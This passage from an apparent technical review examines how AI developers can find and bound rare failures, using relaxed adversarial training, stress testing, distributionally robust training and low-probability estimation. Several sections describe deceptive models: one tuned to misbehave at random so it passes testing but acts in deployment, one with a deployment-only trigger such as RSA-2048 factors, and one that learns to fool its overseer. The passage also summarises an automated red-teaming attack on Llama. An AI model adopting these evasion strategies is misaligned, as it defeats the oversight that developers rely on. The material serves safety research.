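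Hubinger considered the fourth condition the most critical. An overseer can stay uncertain until it has good evidence of safety, which makes it hard for a bad model to pass. A good model must overcome the same uncertainty by being transparent enough for the overseer to rule out failures in situations that nobody can create, while remaining competitive with models trained without this requirement. If no such model exists, the overseer will rightly approve nothing, and the procedure will be safe but unusable.

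The overseer must also be trustworthy, even though the developers build it from a model they don't yet trust. Hubinger proposed building it from an earlier version of the model. Suppose a new version needs at least r training steps beyond version i before it can fool an overseer built from version i. Before that point, the developers can use this overseer to check the versions in between, finding where the unacceptable behaviour began by binary search. They then retrain from just before it. The method works if they know r, or a safe underestimate of it, and if the behaviour doesn't disappear again in a later version.

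A commenter on the essay also worried that penalising a model based on the overseer's judgement could teach it to look acceptable to that overseer rather than to be acceptable, which would make its bad behaviour harder to detect. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main worries. The hope is that the overseer only has to work before the model becomes deceptive, when the model is not trying to fool it and the developers face an ordinary overfitting problem. Hubinger thought this problem could be solved, perhaps by training for an easily verified property that rules out deception.

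### Harm, logical facts and whole deployments

The formula counts every failure equally, but some failures do much more damage than others. Hubinger noted that developers could replace the probability of failure with an expected value. If H is the harm a reply does, the second factor becomes the average harm on inputs that satisfy α:

P(α | deploy) · E[H | α, deploy]

In the example above, suppose that a failure after 2030 does 100 times as much harm as a failure caused by a pasted contract. If one contract failure counts as one unit of harm, the date scores 3 × 10^-5 and the contract scores 10^-6, so the date now ranks first. Developers now need a third estimate, the amount of harm, and if the harm can be extremely large, the ranking may depend mostly on how they measure it.

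Some pseudo-inputs also involve mathematical facts that nobody has settled. Ordinary probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, even if no one has proved it, so it can't represent the overseer's uncertainty about these facts. Hubinger suggested asking the overseer to price a bet instead. The bet pays $1 if A and B are both true and refunds the stake if B is false, and the overseer states the stake q at which it would expect to break even. It gains and loses nothing if B is false and expects to gain P(A | B) − q if B is true, so it breaks even when q = P(A | B), which is the probability used in the penalty. If the overseer is sure that B is false, it breaks even at any stake, so its answer is uninformative.

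Another footnote adapts the penalty to a whole deployment, treated as a fixed collection of inputs. It multiplies the probability that some input in the collection satisfies α by the probability that there is an input for which α implies a failure. Read literally, this does not work, because "α implies a failure" is true of any input that does not satisfy α. A single such input makes the second statement true, however safe the model is. The second factor should be the probability that some input both satisfies α and causes a failure, given that at least one input satisfies α. The product is then the probability of at least one such failure in the deployment, which is the right quantity if even one would be a catastrophe.

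### Proposing a trigger and recognising one

Even with a perfect probability model, the adversary has to propose the right α. A commenter on *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* objected that this may be much harder than the dangerous model's task, which is only to recognise its trigger when it arrives. Checking an answer is often far easier than finding one. For example, it is quick to check that two numbers multiply to a third, but factoring the product can be impractical.

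The commenter also suggested a partial answer. A model that plans to misbehave in a certain situation presumably already represents that situation in some form. An adversary that could read the model well enough could find the plan there instead of inventing the trigger itself. It could also name "an input that contains the factors" of a number as the trigger without factoring the number.

This answer doesn't cover a model that has no plan. The commenter reported a conversation in which Hubinger pointed to the essay's discussion of models that behave well only because they lack some information or enough time to think. Such a model might turn deceptive after reading a particular argument in deployment, even though nothing inside it had previously represented that argument as a trigger. The adversary would have to predict how the model would change its mind, which could be about as hard as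 finding the argument itself. The commenter asked whether every unplanned failure is of this kind and how serious a challenge these failures pose. The difficulty depends largely on how specific the adversary's description has to be. The adversary might easily think of "an input that changes the model's aims", but the overseer would then have to judge how likely such an input is and how the model would respond.

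### Searching for the most likely accident

Engineers who test aircraft and vehicles also look for failures that are both possible and likely. Their method, adaptive stress testing, runs the system in a simulator while a second program controls everything that would normally be random, such as other pilots' manoeuvres or errors in a sensor. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, explain why finding a failure is not enough. An oncoming car can always swerve at the last moment and cause a crash that no driver could avoid, so the answer to "can it crash?" is almost always yes. They look for the most likely path to a failure:

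max over x_0, x_1, … of ∏ p(x_t | s_t), with the final state in E

Here s_t is the state of the simulation at time t, x_t is the disturbance the program chooses, p is the probability density of that disturbance in normal operation, and E is the set of failures. The program learns by trial and error from a reward. At each step it receives log p(x_t | s_t), which is lower for less likely disturbances. If the run ends in a failure, the program also receives a fixed bonus. Otherwise it receives a penalty that grows with how far the run was from a failure. The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product of the densities, so if the bonus is large enough, the most likely failure earns the highest possible total reward.

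Lee and colleagues applied this to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. They defined a failure as a near miss, in which two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Their search found near misses in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 encounters between three. Ordinary random simulation found none in the two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time. In one near miss, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the system had issued its instructions but before the pilots had reacted, so one pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. The team gave its findings to the developers of ACAS X, and the results formed part of the case for certifying it.

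That near miss had a probability density of 5.3 × 10^-18, which describes one exact sequence of manoeuvres. It doesn't estimate how often aircraft nearly collide, because countless slightly different sequences would end the same way. A pseudo-input such as "the aircraft cross in altitude before the pilots react" would cover all of them, so its probability would be much closer to the total for near misses. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) points out that the likeliest failure sets a limit on how likely any other failure can be. This limit applies to each path separately, and only if the search has found the likeliest one, but the paper warns that the search can settle on a path that is merely better than its neighbours.

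Engineers need a different kind of test to measure the total risk. In a study cited by Lee and colleagues, MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated 5,956,128 encounters drawn from a statistical model of air traffic. The probability of a near miss was 2.179 × 10^-4 with the older warning system and 1.744 × 10^-4 with ACAS X, a reduction of about 20%. The engineers could use these figures to judge the system's overall safety and the stress tests to find situations that still needed work.

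The results depend on p, just as Hubinger's penalty depends on the overseer. Some of the near misses began when one aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards another. Lee and colleagues believe that such manoeuvres are even rarer than their model predicts, because real pilots receive an earlier traffic alert, which the simulator omits. Each search also started from a fixed arrangement of aircraft, and the likelihood covered only what happened afterwards, so a path could score well even if its starting arrangement was unlikely to occur.

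The definition of failure also matters. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) tested a simulated car at a pedestrian crossing in three scenarios and counted any collision as a failure. In two of them, the search found collisions that the team blamed on pedestrians walking into the car's path, which didn't help show how to improve the car. The other scenario exposed a real fault in the car, which ignored people approaching the crossing until they had stepped into the road. The team proposed counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, but that would require a formal definition of responsibility.

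Engineers still use the method. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the same objective to ships. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tried it on the software of a commercial self-driving truck. They added errors to the truck's estimate of another vehicle's position as that vehicle cut in front of it. They compared ordinary random simulation, adaptive stress testing and a diffusion model trained to generate a varied sample of failures.

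| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 2,000 | 0% | not applicable |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

A log-probability closer to zero means a likelier sequence of errors. Adaptive stress testing caused far more collisions than diffusion sampling, but they were much less likely, even though it is designed to find the most likely failure. It also kept repeating a single pattern of errors. The reward was partly responsible. In preliminary runs, raising the penalty for ending without a collision from 1,000 to 10,000 increased the collision rate from 72% to 96% but lowered the average log-probability from −2,124 to −5,360. A large penalty makes causing any collision matter more than causing a likely one. An adversary in Hubinger's scheme could fail in the same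 way and report a product well below the true maximum, which is itself only a lower bound on the risk.

Warner and colleagues chose a noise model instead of measuring real sensor errors. They treated it as an upper limit on the errors of any sensor that met the truck's specification, and argued that such a sensor should be at least as safe as in their simulations. This combines the two approaches, because the specification limits which sensors are allowed and the noise model gives a probability to each error within that limit. There is no comparable specification for the people who write to a chatbot.

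*ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless adapted the method to language models by training one model, the attacker, to continue harmless Reddit conversations in ways that would lead a second model to produce unsafe text. The attacker earned rewards for eliciting unsafe replies and for writing text to which the second model assigned high probability. Against Llama-3.1 8B, 39.0% of its attacks led to a reply that an automated classifier rated as probably unsafe, compared with 7.4% for the best other method tested. Its text was slightly less predictable than that of a model with no attack training, which got an unsafe reply 2.6% of the time.

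A setting in the reward controlled the trade-off between attack success and natural text, and more successful attackers tended to write less natural text. But the reward adds the two scores, so it does not rank attacks by the product of their probabilities as Hubinger's formula does. It also divides the log-probability by the length of the text, so it measures how natural the text is per word, not how likely the whole message is. Most importantly, the probabilities come from the model under test, so they reflect its training data, and its users may write about quite different things.

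## What each approach guarantees

An adversary can show developers which failures to fix first, but developers also need to make some claim about undiscovered failures before they release a model. A constraint and a deployment distribution support different claims about those failures, and different events can make each claim false.

### The two statements

A worst-case guarantee means that C(M(x)) = 0 for every x in the allowed set S. An average-case guarantee means that P(C(M(x)) = 1) ≤ ε for x drawn from D, the distribution developers expect in deployment.

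| | Worst-case guarantee | Average-case guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| What developers must know | The exact boundary of S | D, or at least how to sample from it |
| How they can establish it | A proof, or a test of every input in S | Random testing, at a stated level of confidence |
| What it leaves open | Every input outside S | Failures on inputs that are rare under D |
| What voids it | Inputs from outside S reach the model | Deployment inputs follow a different distribution |

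Developers can convert either guarantee into the other, but they lose a lot by doing so. If 99.9% of deployment queries fall inside S, a worst-case guarantee on S implies a failure probability of at most 0.1%, which still allows a million failures in a billion queries. In the other direction, suppose that S is finite, that D is uniform over S, and that the model always gives the same reply to the same input. A single failing input then has probability 1/|S|, so a bound ε below 1/|S| rules out every failure. For the 10^94 possible strings of twenty tokens, ε would have to be below 10^-94.

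### What clean testing buys

Suppose a model answers n test queries without failing and then answers m queries in deployment. All the queries are independent and come from the same distribution, so the model has the same unknown probability p of failing on each. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger calculates the chance of a failure in deployment using a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely before testing.

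For a given p, the chance of n clean queries is (1 − p)^n. Averaged over all values of p, this is

∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1), with p running from 0 to 1.

In the same way, the average chance of n + m clean queries is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that deployment is clean, given that the tests were:

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

The chance of at least one failure in deployment is therefore

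m/(n + m + 1).

| Clean tests (n) | Deployment queries (m) | Chance of a failure in deployment | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 99.9999% | 3 × 10^-3 |
| 1 million | 1 billion | 99.9% | 3 × 10^-6 |
| 1 billion | 1 billion | 50% | 3 × 10^-9 |
| 100 billion | 1 billion | 1% | 3 × 10^-11 |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 0.1% | 3 × 10^-9 |

Testing that finds no failures gives strong reassurance only if developers run far more test queries than users will send. Hubinger correctly called the uniform prior conservative, since it assigns a 99.9% probability to the model failing more than once in a thousand queries. But the Jeffreys prior, a common and milder alternative that puts more weight on failure rates near zero, only roughly halves the estimated chance of a failure in deployment when test queries far outnumber user queries.

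The last column uses the "rule of three", which needs no prior. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of running n tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). This drops to 5% when np reaches 3, so a developer who sees no failures in n tests can say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n. At a failure rate of 10^-11, a billion queries would carry a 1% chance of failure. To show that p is below that rate, the developer would need about 300 billion tests without a failure.

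Only tests of the final model on random draws from D count towards n. A red team's failed attempts do not count, because red teams choose their inputs. If a test finds a failure and the developers retrain the model, the new model has a new p, so strictly speaking n starts again from zero. This happens after every round of adversarial training, even though each round may well make the model safer.

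A bound on p is also a poor measure of harm. Hubinger pointed out that a model might be more likely to misbehave on the inputs that matter most. If the bound allows one failure in a million queries, every failure could still occur on a query where it is especially damaging.

The probability of disaster falls if a deployment can survive one failure. Hubinger estimated numerically that if a disaster takes k failures, its probability is roughly the k-th power of the probability of a single failure, so a 1% chance of one failure becomes a 0.01% chance of two. If the failures must also occur in a row, the approximate probability is lower by a factor of m^(k−1), where m is the number of queries. For k = 2 and a million queries, that gives about one in ten billion. These estimates assume that failures are independent, but a jailbreak that works once will probably work again. Online learning, in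 which the model keeps training after release, can help by letting developers correct early failures before they add up, but not if the first failure is irreversible.

### A model that fails at random on purpose

Hubinger then considered a deceptive model that cannot tell testing from deployment. Its best strategy is to misbehave at random, rarely enough to get through testing but often enough to act at least once in deployment. Suppose it behaves well on each query with probability r. It succeeds if it passes all n tests and then misbehaves at least once in m deployment queries, which has probability

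r^n · (1 − r^m).

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives r^m = n/(n + m). A model that has passed its tests therefore misbehaves in deployment with probability 1 − r^m, or

m/(n + m).

This is almost exactly the result for an ordinary unreliable model with a uniform prior. So if the developers can keep testing and deployment indistinguishable, deliberate random failure is hardly more dangerous than accidental failure. They are also likely to catch the model, because when n is much larger than m, the chance r^n that it passes every test is about 1/e, or 37%. With a billion tests and a million deployment queries, the model has a 37% chance of passing and then a 0.1% chance of acting, so its overall chance of success is about 0.04%.

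Keeping training and deployment indistinguishable is the hard part, because a deceptive model looks for differences between them. Hubinger suggested reading the model's beliefs about how the two settings differ and using the model only on inputs it considers likely in training. Developers could also train the model until its beliefs about the two settings match. Both ideas need tools that reliably extract a model's beliefs, even when the model would gain from hiding them.

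### How a bound weakens when the distribution shifts

An average-case guarantee still partly holds when the deployment distribution differs from the training distribution, as long as developers can limit the difference. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes the guarantee as giving no protection once the distributions differ, which is right only if there is no limit on the difference.

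One way is to cap the density ratio. Let D be the test distribution and D′ the deployment distribution, and suppose that no input becomes more than W times likelier:

D′(x) ≤ W · D(x) for every x.

Suppose input x has probability D(x) in testing and D′(x) in deployment, and the failure probability in testing is p. If D′(x) is at most W times D(x) for every failing input, the failure probability in deployment is at most Wp, because it is the sum of D′(x) over those inputs. For example, if p is 10^-9 and W is 1,000, the bound is 10^-6. The failure probability reaches this bound only if every failing input is 1,000 times as likely in deployment as in testing. The limit W must hold for every input that can cause a failure, including kinds that testers never thought of. If such an input can occur in deployment but has probability zero in testing, no finite W exists.

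Statisticians more often measure a shift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the density ratio over deployment inputs:

KL(D′ ‖ D) = Σ D′(x) · ln( D′(x)/D(x) )

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose developers know that the divergence is at most 1 nat. The most damaging shift within this budget multiplies the probability of all failing inputs by one factor and scales everything else down slightly. If the failure probability rises from p to p′, such a shift uses

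p′ · ln(p′/p) + (1 − p′) · ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) nats.

If a model fails on one in a billion test queries (p = 10^-9), it could fail on about 6% of deployment queries (p′ ≈ 0.059) when the deployment distribution has a KL divergence of 1 nat from the test distribution.

| Failure probability in testing | Highest in deployment, W = 1,000 | Highest in deployment, KL = 1 nat |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 10^-3 | 0.095 |
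| 10^-9 | 10^-6 | 0.059 |
| 10^-18 | 10^-15 | 0.027 |

The two measures differ so much because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, while a density-ratio cap limits the largest ratio. In the middle row, the KL shift makes failing inputs 59 million times more likely, but the logarithm of 59 million is only about 18. Because those inputs make up 6% of deployment queries, they add only about 1 nat to the average. The cap would forbid this shift unless W were at least 59 million. Under the KL budget, making the failure rate in testing a billion times lower only halves the worst-case failure rate in deployment.

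Two shifts with the same KL divergence can also have very different effects. Suppose developers restrict a model to one group of customers who send 37% of its traffic. That shift also measures 1 nat, but it makes each remaining query at most 2.7 times as likely, so the failure probability rises to at most 2.7 × 10^-9. Developers who know only the KL divergence cannot tell this harmless case from the one in which 6% of queries fail. To keep p′ below 10^-6 by limiting KL divergence alone, they would have to hold it to about six millionths of a nat, which would be very hard to verify for real conversations.

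### Protecting against a set of distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation builds the shift into training. Developers choose a set U of distributions that deployment might follow and train for the worst of them:

min over θ of max over Q in U of E[ L(θ, x) ], with x drawn from Q

If U contains only D, the method is ordinary training on the average loss. If U contains every distribution over S, the maximizing distribution puts all its probability on the worst input, so the objective is the worst-case loss. Sets between these two give intermediate guarantees.

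If U contains every distribution that satisfies a density-ratio cap of W, the worst expected loss is the average loss over the worst 1/W of inputs, because the most damaging shift moves as much probability as the cap permits onto the highest losses. With W = 100, training concentrates on the worst 1% of inputs. This is a sensible compromise for moderately rare failures, but a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs still makes up at most one in ten million inputs after reweighting.

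Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, ran into the extreme case when they replaced the single worst change to each image with a worst distribution of changes. With no further restriction, the worst distribution collapses to one point and the method becomes ordinary adversarial training. They prevented this by rewarding the adversary for entropy, a measure of how spread out its distribution is:

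max over distributions q on S of E[ L(θ, x + δ) ] + λH(q), with δ drawn from q

Here H is the entropy and λ sets its weight. The solution gives every allowed change a probability proportional to exp(L/λ), so changes with a higher loss are more likely, but no single change gets all the probability. Over 100 test images, the adversarial examples from the learned distribution were 1.95 apart on average, compared with 1.56 for repeated runs of projected gradient descent. Dong and colleagues hoped that training on more varied examples would protect against attacks the developers had not used. However, the probabilities come from the loss, so they do not reflect how often anyone would send a given change.

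A smoothed adversary also has a limited choice of distributions, but it can choose a new one for each input. The idea comes from smoothed analysis, a way of explaining why algorithms with terrible worst cases usually run well in practice. In the version studied by Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, the adversary sees everything that has happened so far and then picks a distribution, from which the next input is drawn at random. The distribution can't make any input more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under a fixed base distribution, such as the uniform one.

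A smoothed adversary must draw each input from a distribution that isn't too concentrated, with smaller values of σ allowing more concentration. Over T rounds against such an adversary, a learner can make only slightly more mistakes than the best fixed rule in hindsight. The excess grows roughly as √(T · V · log(1/σ)), where V, the VC dimension, measures how rich the set of possible rules is. Without smoothing, no such bound is possible even for some very simple sets of rules, such as those that answer yes above a certain cutoff. An unrestricted adversary can keep choosing numbers in the shrinking gap where the cutoff might lie, so the learner has to keep guessing. A smoothed adversary rarely hits the gap once it is small.

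The restriction caps the density ratio at W = 1/σ. If a fixed model has failure probability p under the base distribution, it fails with probability at most p/σ in each round, whatever the adversary has learned. Over T rounds, the chance of any failure is at most Tp/σ. The guarantee therefore covers attackers who adapt, provided that they cannot put too much probability on inputs that are rare under the base distribution. It does not cover someone who can paste an exact string into a chatbot, because they can put all the probability on one such input.

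### Allowing a small share of bad perturbations

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, kept the allowed set of changes to an image but dropped the demand that a classifier resist all of them. They chose a distribution over the set, usually uniform, and a tolerance ρ. The classifier h handles an image x with label y acceptably if

P(h(x + δ) ≠ y) ≤ ρ.

With ρ = 0.01, the model must classify an image correctly under at least 99% of the random changes to it. The goal of training is to maximise the share of images that meet this condition.

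Allowing a small tolerance makes the problem far easier in high dimensions. Robey and colleagues analysed the classification of two overlapping clouds of points under changes of limited total length. Requiring resistance to every change reduces accuracy no matter how many dimensions there are. For any fixed tolerance ρ above zero, the loss of accuracy shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, because a random change in many dimensions hardly moves a point in any one direction. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, 99% of random changes push a point towards the classifier's boundary by less than about 4% of the greatest possible push. Covering all but one in a billion random changes raises this figure to only about 11%.

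Learning can also provably require far fewer examples than in the worst-case setting. The thesis Robey (2025), *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, states broadly that the method needs as many examples as ordinary training, but the underlying proposition shows this only for some specially constructed families of classifiers.

One network was trained to minimise the average loss over the worst share ρ of random changes to its inputs. This is distributionally robust optimisation applied to the noise, with a density-ratio cap of 1/ρ. On CIFAR-10, the network was right on at least 99% of random changes for 88.55% of test images, compared with 82.90% for the best other method. Its accuracy was 93.82% on unchanged images but 0.71% against projected gradient descent, which searches for changes that cause errors. A network can therefore satisfy the probabilistic condition on most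 images and still fail on nearly all of them under such a search.

This kind of guarantee may not need its own training method. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 models trained on seven datasets and concluded that ordinary adversarial training usually protects better against random changes than methods designed to do so. But its measure leaves out images that a model gets wrong before any change. The table shows its results for one network design on CIFAR-10. An added column multiplies each result by the model's accuracy on unchanged images to estimate the corresponding share of all images.

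| Training | Accuracy on untouched images | Withstand 99% of random changes (share of correctly classified images) | Withstand 99% of random changes (share of all images) | Accuracy against the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 89.82% | about 85% | 0% |
| Random noise added | 94.17% | 94.90% | about 89% | 0% |
| Worst share of noise | 89.91% | 92.56% | about 83% | 0% |
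| Adversarial | 83.83% | 98.01% | about 82% | 46.34% |

Adversarial training ranks first by *PRBench*'s measure, which leaves out images the model already misclassifies, and last when all images count. *PRBench* criticises the code of Robey and colleagues for including misclassified images, on the grounds that being consistently wrong is not robustness. The criticism is fair when measuring how many errors a change adds. Deployment weighting, though, depends on the total failure rate, which includes images the model would have got wrong anyway. Training with random noise gives the lowest total failure rate and is about ten times faster than adversarial training. Its advantage disappears under noise much stronger than in training. When the changes were four times as large, the adversarially trained network kept 94.85% of its correct answers and the noise-trained one kept 70.48%.

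*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) combines random noise with adversarial search. It proves a lower bound on the share of random changes a classifier withstands and trains networks to raise that bound. The paper expresses the bound through the KL divergence between a distribution of small changes and one that favours high losses, but most of the terms cancel, leaving Markov's inequality applied to the average loss over random changes. With the loss used in the paper, an error requires a value of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, because the correct label must have a probability of one half or less. An average loss of 0.01 therefore proves that at most 1.4% of random changes cause an error. As in ordinary training, the bound is of little use for very rare failures.

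The method draws adversarial examples and gives the most damaging ones less weight to correct for oversampling them. In effect, it minimises the average loss under random noise, using adversarial search to choose the samples. The team reports that the method consistently improved robustness to random changes, and that the same weights also helped when added to standard adversarial training.

### Whether exponentially rare failures matter

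Researchers disagree about whether a safety method must find exponentially rare failures, which are so rare that no feasible amount of random testing would reveal one. Those who consider this demand too strong argue that developers need the probability of catastrophe to be very low, not zero. If a model must work for a certain time, running it for that long in n simulated environments can reduce the chance of failure to about 1/n. This requires a great deal of simulation, but the amount grows only in proportion to the safety required, and the method needs no adversary.

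Their opponents accept this for random failures but reject it for failures with a trigger. A model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048 would pass any number of simulations, because nobody can put the factors into one. If someone publishes the factors, the trigger may appear in deployment within days. One proposed answer is to train the model only in synthetic environments drawn from a very broad distribution, on the assumption that the real world comes from the same distribution. The model would then have no way to recognise deployment. Critics doubt that such a model could compete with one trained on real text, which reveals the date and much else about whether a test is under way.

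Much of this disagreement is about W, the cap on the density ratio, which is how much more likely an input is in deployment than in testing. A failure is exponentially rare only relative to a particular distribution. If it is equally rare in deployment, developers can safely ignore it. The RSA-2048 trigger is exponentially rare in testing but may be common in deployment, so there is no useful cap on the ratio, and passing the tests gives almost no assurance against the trigger.

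Image classifiers show that this gap can be very large even without a deceptive model. In 3,072 dimensions, fewer than one in 10^190 random changes move a point even half as far in a given direction as the largest allowed change would. In practice, random noise never produces such a change, but a gradient search finds damaging changes in a few steps. A probabilistic guarantee is therefore enough for a camera affected only by random noise, but it offers no protection against a person who can run the search.

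High stakes change the value of ε, and therefore how much evidence developers need, but they don't settle the choice between the two approaches either. Ziegler and colleagues aim to avoid worst-case failures wherever a single action could be catastrophic, but nobody would worry about a catastrophe with a probability of 10^-30 over a model's whole deployment.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an essay by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposes a way to keep the probabilistic aim without relying on clean tests. Developers would estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe on a described distribution of inputs, then train it until the estimate is acceptably small. They must derive the estimate from the model's internal workings, without ever assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. They can still use samples to learn about the inputs,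 such as how often people ask for homework help, because nothing has optimised the world's questions to mislead developers, whereas training has optimised the model to look good, and possibly to deceive.

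## Estimating a very small failure probability on a given distribution

A plan that relies on probabilities needs a way to estimate how likely failures are when they are too rare to observe. Researchers call this low probability estimation. They usually assume that they know the input distribution exactly, which separates calculating the probability from predicting what users will enter. Below, p(x) is the probability of input x and ε is the probability of failure under p.

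### Why plain sampling returns zero

The obvious method is to draw n inputs from p, run the model on each and report the share that fail. If ε is 10^-8 and n is 65,536, the chance of seeing even one failure is about 0.07%. The method therefore almost always returns zero, as it would if ε were 10^-20. When a run does contain a failure, the estimate is 1/65,536, about 1,500 times too high.

Plain sampling with n samples estimates a failure probability ε with a typical relative error of about 1/√(nε). An estimate within about 10% of the truth therefore requires 100/ε samples, or ten billion when ε is 10^-8.

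### Sampling where failures are common

Importance sampling draws inputs from a second distribution q, under which failures are common, and corrects for the change:

ε = E[ (p(x)/q(x)) · C(M(x)) ], with x drawn from q.

Each failure has weight p(x)/q(x), so a failure that is a thousand times more likely under q than under p counts as a thousandth of a failure. The formula is exact as long as every failing input that can occur under p can also occur under q.

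Suppose a model reads three words, drawn independently, and fails on only one combination. Each word in that combination has a probability of 1/100, so ε is 10^-6. The developers choose a q that raises the probability of each of these words to 1/2. One draw in eight now fails, on average, and each failure has a weight of 10^-6 ÷ (1/8) = 8 × 10^-6. In 1,000 draws they expect 125 failures, which gives an estimate of 125 × 8 × 10^-6 / 1,000 = 10^-6. The typical error is about 8%. Plain sampling would need about 140 million draws to match that error.

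Suppose the model also fails on a second combination, made of three different words that are just as common. The true ε is then 2 × 10^-6. The developers do not know about the second combination, and their q produces it only about once in eight million draws. Almost every run of 1,000 draws will therefore give about 10^-6, half the true value, with a small apparent error and no sign of the missing combination. The method is still correct on average, but only because about one run in 8,000 includes the second combination, with a weight of nearly 8, and returns an estimate almost 4,000 times too high.

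Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can supply q if developers can compute the ratio p(x)/q(x). Developers can compute it for a program that searches by random steps with known probabilities, but not for human red-teamers, because nobody knows the probability that a contractor will write a particular prompt.

### A temperature between average and worst case

To choose q, developers need a score s(x) that rises as the model gets closer to failing. Wu and Hilton then use

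q(x) = p(x) · exp(s(x)/T) / Z

where T is a temperature and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Among all distributions, this q has the highest value of

E[s(x)] − T · KL(q ‖ p), with x drawn from q.

The definition of q gives s(x) = T · ln(q(x)/p(x)) + T · ln Z. Substituting this into the objective for any distribution r gives T · ln Z − T · KL(r ‖ q). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when r = q. The objective subtracts T units of score for each nat of KL divergence of r from the original distribution p.

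The example below has three kinds of input and shows how often q produces each one at different temperatures.

| Input | p(x) | Score | Share at T = 10 | Share at T = 1 | Share at T = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 0.999 | 0 | 99.7% | 4.3% | practically 0% |
| Unusual request | 10^-3 | 10 | 0.3% | 95.7% | practically 0% |
| Random string | 10^-12 | 20 | practically 0% | 0.002% | practically 100% |

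When the temperature T is high, q is close to ordinary traffic, but when T is low, nearly every draw from q has the highest score, however unlikely that input is in practice, and the method becomes a worst-case search. Even then, q never produces an input that has zero probability under p. The inputs with nonzero probability under p therefore act as the allowed set, and T determines how much their probabilities matter.

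ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* makes a similar connection for latent adversarial training, which searches for damaging activations within a fixed distance. This search is equivalent to sampling at temperature zero with a Gaussian p, if we also require p(x) to be above some threshold. A hard limit on the adversary thus excludes all activations below the threshold and treats those above it the same, however probable they are.

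Hubinger's weighting corresponds to T = 1 when the score is the logarithm of the model's failure rate on x. Then q(x) is proportional to p(x) · P(C | x), which is Hubinger's product applied to single inputs instead of descriptions. This q is also the distribution of the inputs that cause failures in deployment. But Z then equals ε, so computing q exactly would require already knowing ε. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes the same circularity for a model's replies, where the ideal score for a partly written reply is the probability that it will end in a failure. Practical methods therefore use a cruder, computable score.

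### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Multilevel splitting, which dates from work on particle transmission in 1951, breaks one very small probability into several larger ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted it to neural networks. Let the score s(x) reach zero when the model fails, and choose levels L_1 < L_2 < … < L_K = 0. Then

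ε = P(s ≥ L_1) · P(s ≥ L_2 | s ≥ L_1) · … · P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_(K−1)).

If every factor is 1/10, a failure probability of 10^-9 takes nine factors, and a few thousand samples are enough to estimate each one.

In their main experiment, Webb and colleagues drew 10,000 inputs from p and set the first level so that a tenth of them passed. They discarded the rest and copied the inputs that passed until they had 10,000 again. They then moved each copy through 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that took it below the level, so that the copies spread out over the region above it. They repeated this at each new level until the level reached zero. Because a model may never fail, they also stopped if the running product fell below a preset minimum, and reported a failure probability of zero.

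They tested this on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Earlier researchers had formally proved whether each of 500 safety properties could be violated, and 172 could. Splitting found violations of all 172 and none of the other 328. Plain sampling with ten billion draws missed eight of the 172 and took about three minutes per property, compared with about three seconds for splitting.

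In these tests, p was uniform over an allowed set, so ε measured the share of the set on which the network failed. This adds to a worst-case test, which shows only whether the share is zero. In one experiment, Webb and colleagues measured this share while training a digit classifier, throughout, to provably resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. As training went on, the share of damaging changes fell when they allowed changes of up to 0.2, but with a limit of 0.3 it began to rise again after about 20 rounds.

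Webb and colleagues warn that their method may not suit a setting with an effective adversary, who needs only one failing input. That input may lie in a region whose probability is below the preset minimum, or even zero.

### Rare tokens in small transformers

Wu and Hilton extended the problem to language models. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and always took the highest-scoring token, so the same input always produced the same output. They defined "failure" as the model choosing a particular target token.

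The team defined eight input distributions, each producing inputs of 21 to 34 tokens. One produced hexadecimal characters and three produced fragments of Python code. The other four produced capital letters presented as something a person "screamed", English words, Spanish words, and a pattern of letters each followed by a word beginning with it. The team drew the tokens independently, so most of the text was nonsense. It finalised its methods on the first four distributions before trying them on the rest.

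For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs to measure the true token probabilities. They then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each estimation method was limited to about 2^16 (65,536) runs of the model, which is too few for plain sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

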